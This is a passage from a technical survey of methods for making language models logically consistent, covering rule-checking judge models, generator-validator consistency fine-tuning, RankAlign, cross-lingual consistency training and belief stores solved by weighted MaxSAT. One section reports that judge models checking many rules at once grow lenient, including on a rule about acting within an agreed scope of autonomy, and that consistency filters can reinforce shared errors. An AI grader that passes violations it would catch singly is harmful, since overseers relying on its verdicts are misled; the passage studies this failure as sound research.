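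Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, make the same kind of choice for models that check replies against a list of rules. A reply that breaks any one rule breaks the list. Yet Claude Haiku 5.5 found that a reply about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice, then found no violation when given that rule among 57. The researchers rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the whole list matched the verdict implied by its original judgements of the rules one at a time. Inconsistency on new cases fell from 71% to 38%. As intended, training mainly changed the verdicts on the whole list, altering 36% of them but only 4% of those on single rules.

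Liao and colleagues acknowledge that training in the other direction would be equally valid, and they have no correct verdicts to show which works better. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies on each of 57 rules, and the errors are independent, it will flag 44% of harmless replies on at least one rule. Their choice, training the overall verdict to match the verdicts on individual rules, would teach the judge to repeat those errors.

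### Rules with exceptions and blurred edges

Both the semantic loss and these rewards treat a rule as exact, but many true sentences aren't. "Birds fly" is a generic, a statement about what is typical of a kind, and penguins don't make it false. Suppose a model correctly gives 99% to "a penguin is a bird" and 5% to "a penguin can fly". Under the rule that birds fly, its loss is about 2.8, more than double the loss for the confused model in the albatross example. Labelling penguins as birds makes this worse, because the model can then satisfy the rule only by saying that they fly. Calanzone and colleagues illustrate their method with the rule that if an albatross is a bird, it can fly, and they expect a trained model to infer that a cockerel can fly too, though a cockerel is a poor flier at best. They warn that training on incorrect rules can damage a model.

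Vague words cause a different problem. If a man of 180 cm is tall, then surely so is a man of 179 cm, but repeating this step thirty times implies that a man of 150 cm is tall. A sensible model's confidence falls gradually, perhaps from 50% at one height to 49% a centimetre below. The semantic loss for that step is 0.29, because the loss treats the two answers as independent and so puts the probability of "yes" followed by "no" at 25.5%. Similarly, giving 50% to both a statement and its denial satisfies the definition of negation consistency, but the loss is 0.69, and it reaches zero only when the model is certain that one is true and the other false. The loss therefore penalises uncertainty as well as contradiction, which is wrong for borderline cases. Calanzone and colleagues note that the independence assumption can bias what a model learns.

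Allowing "unsure" as a third answer avoids some of the problems with forcing a yes-or-no judgment. Liao and colleagues score "no" (no violation) as 0, "unsure" as ½ and "yes" as 1, and give a list of rules the highest score of any rule in it. A judge that is unsure about one rule and finds no violation of the rest should therefore be unsure about the list. The third answer also lets a judge move from "tall" to "unsure" to "not tall" as heights decrease, rather than jumping straight from "tall" to "not tall".

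A model also needs a third answer when asked what follows from a set of premises. "An albatross is a bird" proves neither that the albatross is asleep nor that it is awake, so the model should answer "no" to both "Do the premises prove it?" and "Do they prove the opposite?" A negation constraint on those two questions would force a wrong answer. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a reward with a separate "Unknown" verdict for such cases. The reward scores the verdict against the correct label and the model's final answer, but does not require a proof.

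## Agreement between the answers a model gives and the answers it accepts

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8" and "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2024) uses this example to introduce generator-validator consistency. A model is a generator when it produces an answer and a validator when it judges one, and it is consistent if the validator accepts what the generator offers as correct. Developers depend on both roles because they use language models to write replies and to grade them.

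The obvious test is to ask a model whether its own answers are right and count how often it says yes. A validator that says "correct" to everything would get a perfect score, so Li and colleagues add a coin toss. On some tasks they ask the generator, at random, for either a right answer (r = 1) or a deliberately wrong one (r = −1). The validator's verdict v is 1 for "true" and −1 for "false", and the pair is consistent if the two match:

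$$c = \mathbb{1}\left[\,r = v\,\right]$$

On other tasks, they show the validator two texts in random order, such as a sentence and a rewrite that should be funnier, and check whether it picks the rewrite. On both kinds of task, a validator that always gives the same reply scores about 50%.

In June 2023, the answers GPT-4 gave agreed with the answers it accepted 76% of the time. It scored 95% on trivia questions and 94% on rewriting text in a given style, but 62% on puzzles about changing one number in an equation to reach a new total. On requests that conflicted with a persona it had to adopt, it scored 52%. GPT-3.5 averaged higher, at 79%, mainly because it often declined the conflicting requests and named its persona as the reason, which made its responses easy to validate.

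### Why checking can fail where answering succeeds

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found no clear evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku checks a statement such as "7+8=15" by working out the sum and comparing. The researchers asked the model to say yes or no to the statement that a banana is yellow, and traced the reply back through the network. One set of attention heads responds when the stated colour fits the banana, and another responds when it clashes. When the researchers strengthened "red" and weakened "yellow" in the input to these heads, the reply flipped from yes to no. The same heads helped check 18+5=23, where they responded to the gap of five between 18 and 23, apparently without the model first computing the sum.

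Checks like these are quick but shallow. They would reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 because the answer is far too large, but they might accept 94, which is even and about the right size. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reported that Claude's mechanisms for knowing a fact and for confirming it aren't connected, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Kamath and colleagues traced only how the model confirms the fact in the banana example, and they call their account of these heads preliminary.

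Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied how four small open models compute answers and how they check them. All four could add two single-digit numbers without error, but the correct sum appeared only in the later layers, after the middle layers had done the checking. The checking relied on attention heads that compare the digits in the written working with those in the final answer. These heads could detect an error if the working gave 5 + 8 = 16 and the final answer was 13 apples, because the digits differed. When both gave 16, Qwen-2.5-1.5B distinguished the faulty solution from a correct one in only 12% of cases, compared with about 60% when the error appeared in only one place.

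Adding activations from a late layer to an early one improved Qwen's accuracy on these repeated errors by around 81%, so the model had the information but did not use it in time. The largest of the four models has 3.8 billion parameters, and larger models may check for errors differently.

### Consistency fine-tuning

Li and colleagues train the two roles on each other's output, without labels:

1. The generator answers a question, sometimes deliberately wrongly.
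2. The validator judges the answer.
3. A filter keeps the pair only if it is consistent.
4. Fine-tuning makes both halves of the kept pairs more likely.
5. The fine-tuned model produces a new set of pairs, and the original model trains on those that pass.

With x_G and y_G for the generator's prompt and answer, and x_V and y_V for the validator's, step 4 is

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\text{kept pairs}} \log\Bigl(p_\theta(y_G \mid x_G) \times p_\theta(y_V \mid x_V)\Bigr)$$

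The generator learns to give answers that the validator accepts, and the validator learns to accept them. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise replies against written principles, the generator learns but the critic stays fixed.

The table shows results for Alpaca-30B, an open model, from 2023. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after one round and after three rounds.

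| Task | Consistency | Generator quality | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 63 / 83 / 97 | 67 / 72 / 73 | 74 / 87 / 83 |
| Changing an equation | 71 / 82 / 97 | 44 / 63 / 48 | 97 / 97 / 96 |
| Persona conflicts | 49 / 87 / 98 | 42 / 78 / 84 | 82 / 92 / 100 |
| Trivia | 80 / 93 / 96 | 66 / 67 / 68 | 65 / 69 / 70 |
| Style | 76 / 91 / 94 | 89 / 92 / 88 | 75 / 83 / 85 |
| Harmful questions | 52 / 80 / 83 | 75 / 87 / 84 | 86 / 96 / 97 |
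| Average | 65 / 86 / 94 | 64 / 76 / 74 | 80 / 87 / 88 |

The main result Li and colleagues report is a rise in consistency from 60% to 93%. The 60% comes from tests in which the model did not reason step by step on the two arithmetic tasks. With the prompts used in training, consistency started at 65% and reached 93% after two rounds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on all the pairs, without the filter, left consistency at 63%, so the gain depended on the filter.

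Accuracy improved, but unevenly. Most of the generator's improvement came from the persona conflicts. The gain there, from 42% to 84%, deserves some caution because GPT-4 did the grading, and GPT-4's own consistency on that task was close to chance. On trivia and style, the validator improved and the generator hardly did. Li and colleagues suggest that the generator was already stronger and the validator learned from it.

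Consistency also rose on material outside the training set. After training on trivia questions from one dataset, the model's consistency on another rose from 71% to 86%. After training on 40 writing styles, it rose from 66% to 87% on 12 new ones, such as "humorous". Li and colleagues count a new style as a new task, although only the adjective in the prompt changes. The format of the validator's question mattered more. When the validator had to call a trivia answer true or false, as in the 7+8 example, instead of choosing between two answers, consistency rose only from 51% to 55%.

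### Whether agreement picks out correct answers

In the first version of the paper, from 2023, Li and colleagues explain the gains by saying that answers on which generator and validator agree are "more likely to be correct". This is true under a condition that is easy to write down. Let g be the share of generated answers that are right, s the chance that the filter keeps a right answer, and f the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The share of right answers among those kept is

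$$\frac{g\,s}{g\,s + (1-g)\,f}$$

The share of right answers is higher among those the validator accepts than among all those generated only if the validator accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If 60% of the generated answers are right, a validator that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the share to 82%. One that accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones raises it to only 61%.

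Li and colleagues found that, on sums, filtering raised the share of Alpaca-30B's generator answers that were right from 66% to 83%, so the filter was about 2.5 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. For the smaller Alpaca-7B, the share rose only from 39% to 43%, and training then lowered the generator's accuracy from 39% to 37%. On trivia, filtering barely improved the answers of either model. Training Alpaca-7B on the filtered trivia answers raised consistency from 69% to 76% and validator accuracy from 60% to 75%, but lowered generator accuracy from 63% to 50%.

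The coin toss reveals a lenient validator but doesn't correct it. If the validator always answers "true", it agrees with the generator whenever the generator is asked for a right answer and disagrees whenever it is asked for a wrong one, so measured consistency is 50%. The filter then keeps every answer the generator offered as right, including the mistakes, each with the verdict "true". Fine-tuning on those pairs trains the validator to keep answering "true".

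Errors shared by the generator and validator are worse because the test doesn't expose them. A model that takes Cusco to be the capital of Peru offers "Cusco" as its right answer, and the validator accepts it. Asked for a wrong answer, it offers "Lima", and the validator rejects it. Both pairs are consistent, so training reinforces both. The repeated errors that Bertolazzi and colleagues report suggest that written reasoning may be similarly vulnerable, because a solution that carries its mistake through to the end looks coherent to a validator that only compares digits.

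Repeating the procedure can also raise agreement without raising accuracy. On the equation puzzles, consistency stayed at 97% from the second round to the third, while the generator's accuracy dropped from 63% to 48%. Li and colleagues found that most of the improvement in accuracy came in the first round, so a developer without labels has a reason to stop early.

### Agreement over every candidate answer

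Li and colleagues' test covers only answers that the generator produced, and each verdict counts simply as a match or a mismatch. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, ask for agreement in degree, over all the candidate answers. For a candidate answer A, they compare two log-odds:

$$l_G = \log\frac{p(A \mid x_G)}{1 - p(A \mid x_G)}, \qquad l_V = \log\frac{p(\text{Yes} \mid x_V)}{p(\text{No} \mid x_V)}$$

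l_G measures how readily the generator gives A (in practice, the first token of A), and l_V measures how strongly the validator accepts it. The measure of consistency is the correlation between l_G and l_V across many questions and answers, including wrong answers.

Suppose a generator gives Lima 60%, Cusco 30% and Arequipa 10%, and the validator accepts them with probabilities of 90%, 20% and 70%. The validator accepts the generator's top answer, so the pair passes Li and colleagues' test. The correlation is still imperfect because the validator scores Arequipa above Cusco and the generator does the reverse. This disagreement matters when a model judges answers it would not have written. A validator that gives every answer the same score has no correlation with the generator, so approving everything isn't rewarded.

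The measure is looser in another respect. Correlation does not depend on the absolute level of the scores, so a validator could reject every answer and still correlate perfectly with the generator, as long as it rejected the answers the generator was more likely to give less firmly than the others.

There is no obvious target for any single log-odds, so RankAlign trains on pairs. It takes two question-answer pairs, w and l, where the generator gave w's answer a clearly higher probability than l's. It then pushes the validator to favour w as well:

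$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{a_w^{\beta}}{a_w^{\beta} + a_l^{\beta}}$$

Here a_w and a_l are the validator's probabilities of "yes" for w and l, and β sets how sharply the loss changes with the difference between them. Suppose the generator gives "insect" for a bee a higher probability than "mammal" for a poodle, but the validator's probability of "yes" is 50% for the bee answer and 80% for the poodle answer. With β = 1, the loss is −ln(0.5/1.3), or 0.96. If the validator's two probabilities were swapped, the loss would be 0.49.

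The loss also falls if the validator becomes less likely to accept that a poodle is a mammal, even though the claim is true. The generator's probability reflects how naturally a phrase continues a sentence as well as whether it is true. "A poodle is a kind of" leads more naturally to "dog" than to "mammal", so a low probability for "mammal" does not mean the model treats the claim as false. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, "mammal" ranked 554th among the examples by generator score, even though the validator preferred "yes".

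The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, with correlations multiplied by 100. The generator score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct answer. It is also multiplied by 100, so 100 means the correct answer always comes first.

| Task | Correlation, before | Correlation, after | Generator score, before | Generator score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories ("a bee is a kind of…") | 76.4 | 94.2 | 19.4 | 22.1 |
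| Synonyms in context | 58.4 | 76.6 | 17.9 | 0.02 |
| Last word of a passage | 6.1 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 52.9 |
| TriviaQA | 19.4 | 56.8 | 52.8 | 9.6 |

Over all tasks and three models, the correlation rose by an average of 31.8 points. Rodriguez and colleagues adapted consistency fine-tuning to fixed lists of answers, and this version left Gemma's correlation on categories and synonyms slightly below where it started. They describe the drop in accuracy as mild, which fits the category task and the Llama models on the last two tasks, but not Gemma on TriviaQA, where the generator nearly stopped producing correct answers. The validator's acceptance of correct answers also fell, from 64% to 40%. Every answer in that dataset is correct, so the fall probably happened because any pair the training loss pushed down was a correct one.

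Training the generator to follow the validator's ranking narrowed the gap less. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the generator's probabilities are better calibrated to begin with. If so, the direction of training should depend on which role is more accurate for the task, which a developer needs some labels to determine.

### Judges that pass the whole list and fail a single rule

A validator's leniency also depends on how many rules it checks at once. Liao and colleagues gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. They compared each judge's verdicts when it checked a rule alone and when it checked the full list. The rate of violations found changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and these changes were almost always decreases with the full list. Many of the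 largest decreases were for style rules such as "Be concise and conversational", but judges also became more lenient on rules that the spec ranks highest, including one about acting within an agreed scope of autonomy.

When Liao and colleagues required the judges to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always followed from the verdicts on the rules. The judges had become more lenient on the rules themselves.

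The whole-list verdict disagreed with the separate verdicts in 10–30% of conversations when the list had two rules and in 40–80% when it had all 57. Some of this increase would occur even without leniency, because false alarms on separate rules add up as the list gets longer. The rule-by-rule comparison is therefore better evidence of leniency than this increase.

Forcing a verdict on every rule reduced the disagreement for three judges and increased it for two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Training worked better, nearly halving the inconsistency of Gemma-4-31B, the judge on which it was tested most fully. The original judge's separate verdicts vary between samples, so the reward for a whole-list verdict was the estimated probability that the separate verdicts implied it. If they implied "yes" 80% of the time, answering "yes" earned 0.8. The trained judge still used all three verdicts,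 and its reasoning grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200 as it considered each rule in more depth.

When a developer filters replies by asking a judge about all the rules in one question, the judge's leniency raises f, the chance of keeping a bad reply. Liao and colleagues did not test whether training with a more consistent judge produces a better model. A softened verdict is not always a mistake, because a rule to be thorough may reasonably excuse a breach of a rule to be concise. Under the researchers' definition, though, breaking any rule breaks the list unless the list itself grants an exception.

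They therefore also tried changing the rules without changing the judge. One copy of Gemma-4-31B rewrote the rules to remove ambiguity while another searched for conversations on which a panel of judges still disagreed. With the two best rewrites, 18% and 21% of new conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4% went from consistent to inconsistent. Both rewrites added rules about which rule prevails in a conflict and when an exemption applies.

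## The same facts in every language

A model is cross-lingually consistent about a fact if its answers mean the same thing whatever language the question is in. This is a case of equivariance, because the answer's language has to change with the question's. A model that answers "London" in English should answer "Londres" in Spanish. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency by comparing a model's direct answers with those obtained by translating the question into a second language, sampling the model's answer in that language, and translating it back. The model is consistent if the two sets of answers have nearly the same distribution.

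The match can't be exact, because a model's probability for the same answer varies a lot between languages. Gemma 3 12B gives "Paris" a 90% probability after "The capital of France is" and 13% after the same phrase in German. Liu and colleagues therefore allow one distribution to be sharpened or flattened before the two are compared. Their experiments use RankC, which measures how similarly the model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages and puts most of the weight on the top ranks.

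### Why languages disagree

The model may have learned the fact in only one language. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili. *X-FACTR* (2020) found that almost half of the facts that multilingual models of the time could recall were accessible in only one language.

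Or the model may hold the fact but fail to retrieve it. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that models recall facts by first retrieving the answer through English-centred mechanisms, then translating it in the later layers. Some errors arise during translation, after the model has formed the right English answer. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) found this in OLMo-2 7B, an open model trained mainly on English. On one Spanish question, "London" ranked high in the model's later layers but "Londres" did not.

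Sometimes answers should differ between languages. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, use the question "What is the emergency number?", to which "911" is a poor answer for most people who ask in Korean. The answer to "Who is the president?" also depends on the country. The language of the question is only weak evidence of which country is meant, since people in some twenty countries might ask in Spanish. Naming the country in the question removes the ambiguity. Disputed borders are harder, because texts in each country's language may state that country's claim as fact, so that the model's answer depends on the language of the question. The accurate answer in both languages is that the border is disputed, but the model may not currently say so in either.

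A consistency objective that compares only the answers can't distinguish these cases. It would treat the emergency number as an error to remove.

### Translated questions with known answers

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune on the same question and answer in many languages, which is a pointwise objective on translated data. Von Rad and colleagues turned 58,807 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into four-option questions in 12 languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali and Swahili. Fine-tuning on these questions raised multiple-choice accuracy by about 4 points on OLMo-2 and 6 to 7 points on Qwen-2.5-7B, which was originally trained on more languages. But when OLMo-2 had to write its own answers, its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points in the trained languages.

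They also tried reinforcement learning with a consistency bonus. The model answers one question in all 12 languages, and the 12 answers are scored as a group. The group gets 1 point for each right answer, 0 for each wrong option and −0.5 for each reply that isn't one of the options, plus a bonus of 1 if all 12 are right. Training compares the scores of eight such groups, so a fact that every group gets wrong in every language produces no update.

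### English as the teacher

A developer without labels can use the model's answers in its strongest language as the target for the others. *Align to the Pivot* (2026) does this for maths problems. The reward is 1 when the answer in the other language matches the model's own English answer, 0.1 when it doesn't and 0 for a badly formatted reply. An English mistake repeated in the other language therefore earns the full reward. *Think Natively* (2025) uses both the English reasoning and the English answer as targets.

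Direct consistency optimization (DCO), the method of Liu and colleagues, lets the developer choose how far each language follows the other. Write p₀ for the original model, x and y for a question and answer in one language, and x′ and y′ for their translations. The training target is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\cdot p_0(y' \mid x')^{\beta}$$

The first factor keeps the result close to the original model, and β sets how strongly the other language influences it. Each language has its own β, and the results are exactly consistent only if the two βs multiply to 1.

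Suppose the model gives Lima, Cusco and Arequipa probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% in English, and 30%, 50% and 20% in Swahili. With β = 1 for both languages, the target in each is 74%, 23% and 3%. With β = 0.1 for English and 10 for Swahili, the English target is close to the model's original English probabilities, while the Swahili target gives Lima more than 99.9%.

Liu and colleagues ran these settings on a multilingual version of MMLU.

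| Setting | RankC | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | | |
| Equal pull | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English follows Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| Swahili follows English | 56.6 | slightly up | +4.2 |

Agreement rose most in the setting that did the most damage, so a developer watching only the agreement score would have picked the wrong teacher. The original model was close to guessing in Swahili, so there was little to gain from moving the languages' answers toward each other.

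When a model's abilities in two languages are closer, knowledge transfers in both directions. On BMLAMA, a set of factual completions such as "Berlin is the capital of", DCO with equal pull raised Qwen2.5-14B's Korean accuracy from 41% to 52% and its French accuracy from 37% to 54%, with no English in the training. When Liu and colleagues paired English with Spanish, English rose from 63% to 69% and Spanish from 45% to 57%. They attribute such gains to the model's confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the model spread its probability more widely when it was wrong than when it was right, so the product of two languages' distributions tends to follow the language in which the model knows the answer.

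### A vote across languages

CALM, a method from Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, does not choose a teacher in advance:

1. Translate each multiple-choice question so that it exists in English, Chinese and French.
2. Sample three answers with reasoning in each language.
3. Take the most common of the nine answers as the winner.
4. Translate a winning answer and its reasoning into the language of each losing answer, and train the model to prefer the winner.

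On commonsense questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 73.1% to 74.1% in English, from 52.1% to 57.6% in Chinese and from 60.8% to 65.0% in French. About half of the winning answers came from English, and the vote was only slightly more accurate than the best single language. When the researchers kept only the pairs whose winner was correct, the trained model did no better (74.0%, 54.3% and 64.1%). They suggest that wrong winners are still useful for training because their reasoning follows the question more closely. It is at least as likely that removing them left too little training data.

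Liu and colleagues compared CALM with DCO on 12 languages. On Qwen2.5-14B, average accuracy outside English rose by 4.1 points with CALM and 9.6 with DCO. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 5.0 points with CALM and rose by 7.6 with DCO. They blame the result on languages in which the models guess, such as Swahili and Yoruba, which they say corrupt the vote. But they left both languages out of this experiment, so something else must explain it.

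These examples show how a vote with one answer per language can pick the right answer or the wrong one. The answers are invented, except for the Arabic answer about Al Shashai, which is correct and came from the real model.

| Language | What is the capital of Peru? | Which country is Rashed Al Shashai from? |
|---|---|---|
| English | Lima | Kuwait |
| French | Lima | Kuwait |
| Spanish | Lima | Kuwait |
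| Swahili | Cusco | Kuwait |
| Arabic | Lima | Saudi Arabia |
| Winner | Lima, 4 to 1 | Kuwait, 4 to 1 |
| Effect of training | Swahili learns the right answer | Arabic loses the right answer |

Wang and colleagues intend CALM for questions that don't depend on culture, but that restriction wouldn't protect the Arabic answer, because Al Shashai's country of origin is the same in every language.

Taking confidence into account as well as votes might preserve a correct answer that the model gives in only one language. Suppose the model gives Saudi Arabia 90% and Kuwait 5% in Arabic, but Kuwait 50% and Saudi Arabia 30% in each of the other four languages. Multiplying the five distributions, as DCO does when every language has equal weight, puts about 70% on Saudi Arabia. The same method can also favor a wrong answer if the model is confident in it in one language and hesitant in the other four.

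*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) extends a label-free reward to several languages. The reward grows as sampled final answers become more uniform. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead uses the correct answers and penalises clusters of similar wrong ones, on the view that shared mistakes are worse than scattered ones.

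### Facts and languages outside the training set

To see how far the gains spread, von Rad and colleagues trained both of their models on the same facts with four methods, including CM-Align, a form of preference training that ties the model's behaviour in other languages to its behaviour in English. They then removed test facts that overlapped with the training set and asked for written answers in ten languages missing from the training data, such as Catalan and Korean. The table also shows the share of multiple-choice test facts on which the model gave the same answer in all 12 training languages. Each cell gives the percentage for OLMo-2, then Qwen-2.5.

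| Method | Written answers correct, untrained languages | Same right answer in all 12 | Same wrong answer in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.3 / 35.8 | 1.7 / 5.3 | 1.5 / 1.7 |
| Translated pairs | 13.0 / 39.9 | 1.8 / 8.7 | 1.1 / 1.5 |
| CM-Align | 22.2 / 39.0 | 4.3 / 6.9 | 1.6 / 1.9 |
| DCO | 17.3 / 35.9 | 6.4 / 11.8 | 4.1 / 3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with labels | 19.2 / 44.0 | 1.9 / 7.7 | 1.4 / 1.7 |

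DCO produced the most agreement across languages, on both right and wrong answers. It added more shared right answers than shared wrong ones, but on OLMo-2 it nearly tripled the number of shared wrong answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, added no shared wrong answers. Training the model to follow its English answers worked best for OLMo-2, which is far better in English than in its other languages, and the labelled reward worked best for Qwen-2.5.

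The large gains in untrained languages may have less to do with shared knowledge than they seem to. Von Rad and colleagues found that most of the improvement from reinforcement learning in OLMo-2 came from fewer incoherent replies, such as random numbers or the word "what". No method reliably improved accuracy on Global-MMLU, a harder multilingual exam.

CALM's benefit to languages outside the vote is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues report that these languages improved. In that experiment Italian rose from 59.8% to 62.3%, but German scored 57.0%, below the 57.5% reported for the original model, and Japanese scored 44.0%, below the reported 49.2%.

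DCO's gains carried over better to other subjects. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 questions about school microeconomics, and RankC rose by 10 to 11 points in anatomy, genetics and maths. Non-English accuracy in college maths rose from 37.5% to about 50%, while English accuracy barely changed. Microeconomics questions don't teach college maths, so the model seems to have become better at using in other languages what it could already do in English.

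### What alignment does to local answers

Developers can also impose agreement inside the network, as ACT does for cued prompts. One such method takes the middle-layer activations for a sentence, averages them over its tokens to get h, and compares them with the activations h′ for the sentence's translation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h, h'))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\cos(h, h_b))}$$

Here cos measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction, and b runs over the other sentences in the batch. The loss falls when translations resemble each other more than they resemble unrelated sentences, so the model can't minimise it by giving every sentence the same activations.

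Han and colleagues tested this on Gemma 12B, alternating the loss with ordinary fine-tuning in English and six other languages. They compared it with fine-tuning on 6,000 translated instruction-and-reply pairs, with cross-lingual optimisation (preference training for replies in the language of the question), and with adding an "English" direction to the activations while the model answers. They tested general knowledge with Global-MMLU and local knowledge with BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday culture. They deleted phrases such as "in Greece" from the BLEnD questions so that the model had to infer the country from the language.

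All four methods improved general knowledge on average but made local answers worse. Aligning the middle layers gained 2.3 points on general knowledge. Cross-lingual optimisation gained 1.9 but lost 3.4 on local questions, the largest loss. Fine-tuning on translated pairs gained only 0.9 but lost the least on local questions. The translated replies are a likely cause of the local losses, since they trained the model to answer in Korean with content written for English speakers.

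The model may still know Greek customs despite the losses. The questions had the country deleted, so a wrong answer may only mean that the model stopped assuming that a question in Greek is about Greece. The person asking still gets a wrong answer.

### Which language should prevail

When a model's answers about a local fact differ between languages, the answer in the local language seems the natural one to trust, and several studies support this. On culture-related tasks in 14 languages, *CulturALL* (2026) reports 36.4% accuracy with English prompts, about 8 points lower than with prompts in the original language. But with the older models that *GeoMLAMA* (2022) tested, Iran was the only country for which prompts in the local language drew out the most knowledge, and English worked better for China and India.

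Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, explain the conflict by separating knowledge from fluency. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages and estimated each model's ability in English and in the local language, on general questions and on local ones:

$$\text{knowledge gap} = (\text{local} - \text{English})_{\text{local questions}} - (\text{local} - \text{English})_{\text{general questions}}$$

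Every model shown did better on general questions in English than in any other language shown. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of cases. If a model answers a question correctly half the time in English, its accuracy in Telugu and Nepali, the weakest languages, would be 23% if the question is general and 43% if it is local. The models evidently have knowledge in Telugu and Nepali that their poor grasp of those languages hides.

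Some of this gap may come from translation. The general questions were translated from English into the other languages and the local ones from those languages into English, so any loss in translation would favour English on general questions and the local language on local ones. Native speakers checked the translations of the local questions and dropped poor ones, which should limit the effect.

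For a developer choosing a teacher, the plain comparison on local questions matters more than the knowledge gap. Chinese does better on Chinese questions and French on French ones, but English still does slightly better on Nepali ones. English would therefore be the better teacher for Nepali questions on average, but following it on every question would erase the local facts that only the Nepali answers get right.

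### Languages as witnesses

Agreement between languages may be better evidence than agreement between paraphrases. Paraphrases of an English question all draw on much the same English text, so a mistake in that text affects them all. Text in different languages has different writers, so answers that agree across languages could come from independent sources. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) notes that native-language Wikipedias often cover regional topics missing from the English one.

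The objection is that much of the text in one language is translated or copied from another. If the French, Spanish and Swahili pages all come from one English article, four languages will repeat its mistake, as in the vote on Al Shashai. Local topics give a language its independent sources, but other languages have the least to add on those topics. Even independent texts may not produce independent answers, because a model that looks facts up through English-centred mechanisms gives the result of one lookup in several languages. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found that when Llama 2 was asked when the school year starts in Japan, its middle layers favoured September, the American answer, and the correct month appeared only in the last layers.

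The figures of von Rad and colleagues allow a rough check of whether a model's answers in different languages are independent. Before any training, when OLMo-2 gave the same answer in all 12 languages, that answer was wrong 47% of the time. For Qwen-2.5, the figure was 24%. If the answers were independent, all 12 would almost never be the same wrong option out of three. Unanimous answers were still right more often than the models' answers in a single language, so agreement carried some information, though very little in OLMo-2. Nobody ran the same test with 12 paraphrases, which would show whether agreement across languages is better evidence than agreement across paraphrases.

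Consistency training also removes whatever independence there was between answers in different languages. After a developer has trained the Swahili answers to follow the English ones, their agreement provides no additional evidence that they are correct.

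## Belief stores and constraint solvers

A developer can also correct a model's answers after it gives them, without changing its parameters. This requires a belief store, a record kept outside the model of statements and whether the model judged them true or false. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) represents each belief as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1. The entry ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9) means that the model answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.9 when asked whether a poodle is a dog.

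Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. They note that a stricter definition could also require "yes" to the statement's paraphrases and implications. The loose definition suits a belief store, which is meant to find contradictory beliefs, because it lets a model hold them.

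### Finding the cheapest repair

The store needs constraints as well as beliefs, such as "nothing is both a bird and a fish", and each constraint also has a weight. A repair gives every statement a new truth value z_i, which may differ from the model's original label l_i. Its cost is the weight of every belief it overturns plus the weight of every constraint it breaks:

$$\min_z \left[\,\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[z_i \ne l_i] \;+\; \sum_c w_c\,\mathbb{1}[z \text{ breaks } c]\right]$$

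Computer scientists call this problem weighted MaxSAT. Ordinary satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values obeys every rule. The weighted MaxSAT problem is to find an assignment that minimizes the total weight of the broken rules, so it has a solution even when the rules conflict.

Suppose a model accepts "a swallow is a bird" with confidence 0.95 and "a swallow is a fish" with confidence 0.60, and the constraint that it can't be both has weight 1. The two statements can be assigned true or false in four ways. The last column repeats the calculation with confidences of 0.55 for "bird" and 0.70 for "fish".

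| Bird | Fish | What it breaks | Cost at 0.95 and 0.60 | Cost at 0.55 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | The constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True | False | The "fish" belief | **0.60** | 0.70 |
| False | True | The "bird" belief | 0.95 | **0.55** |
| False | False | Both beliefs | 1.55 | 1.25 |

Both pairs of weights give consistent results. With the first pair, the solver correctly drops "fish", but with the second it drops "bird" and concludes that a swallow is a fish.

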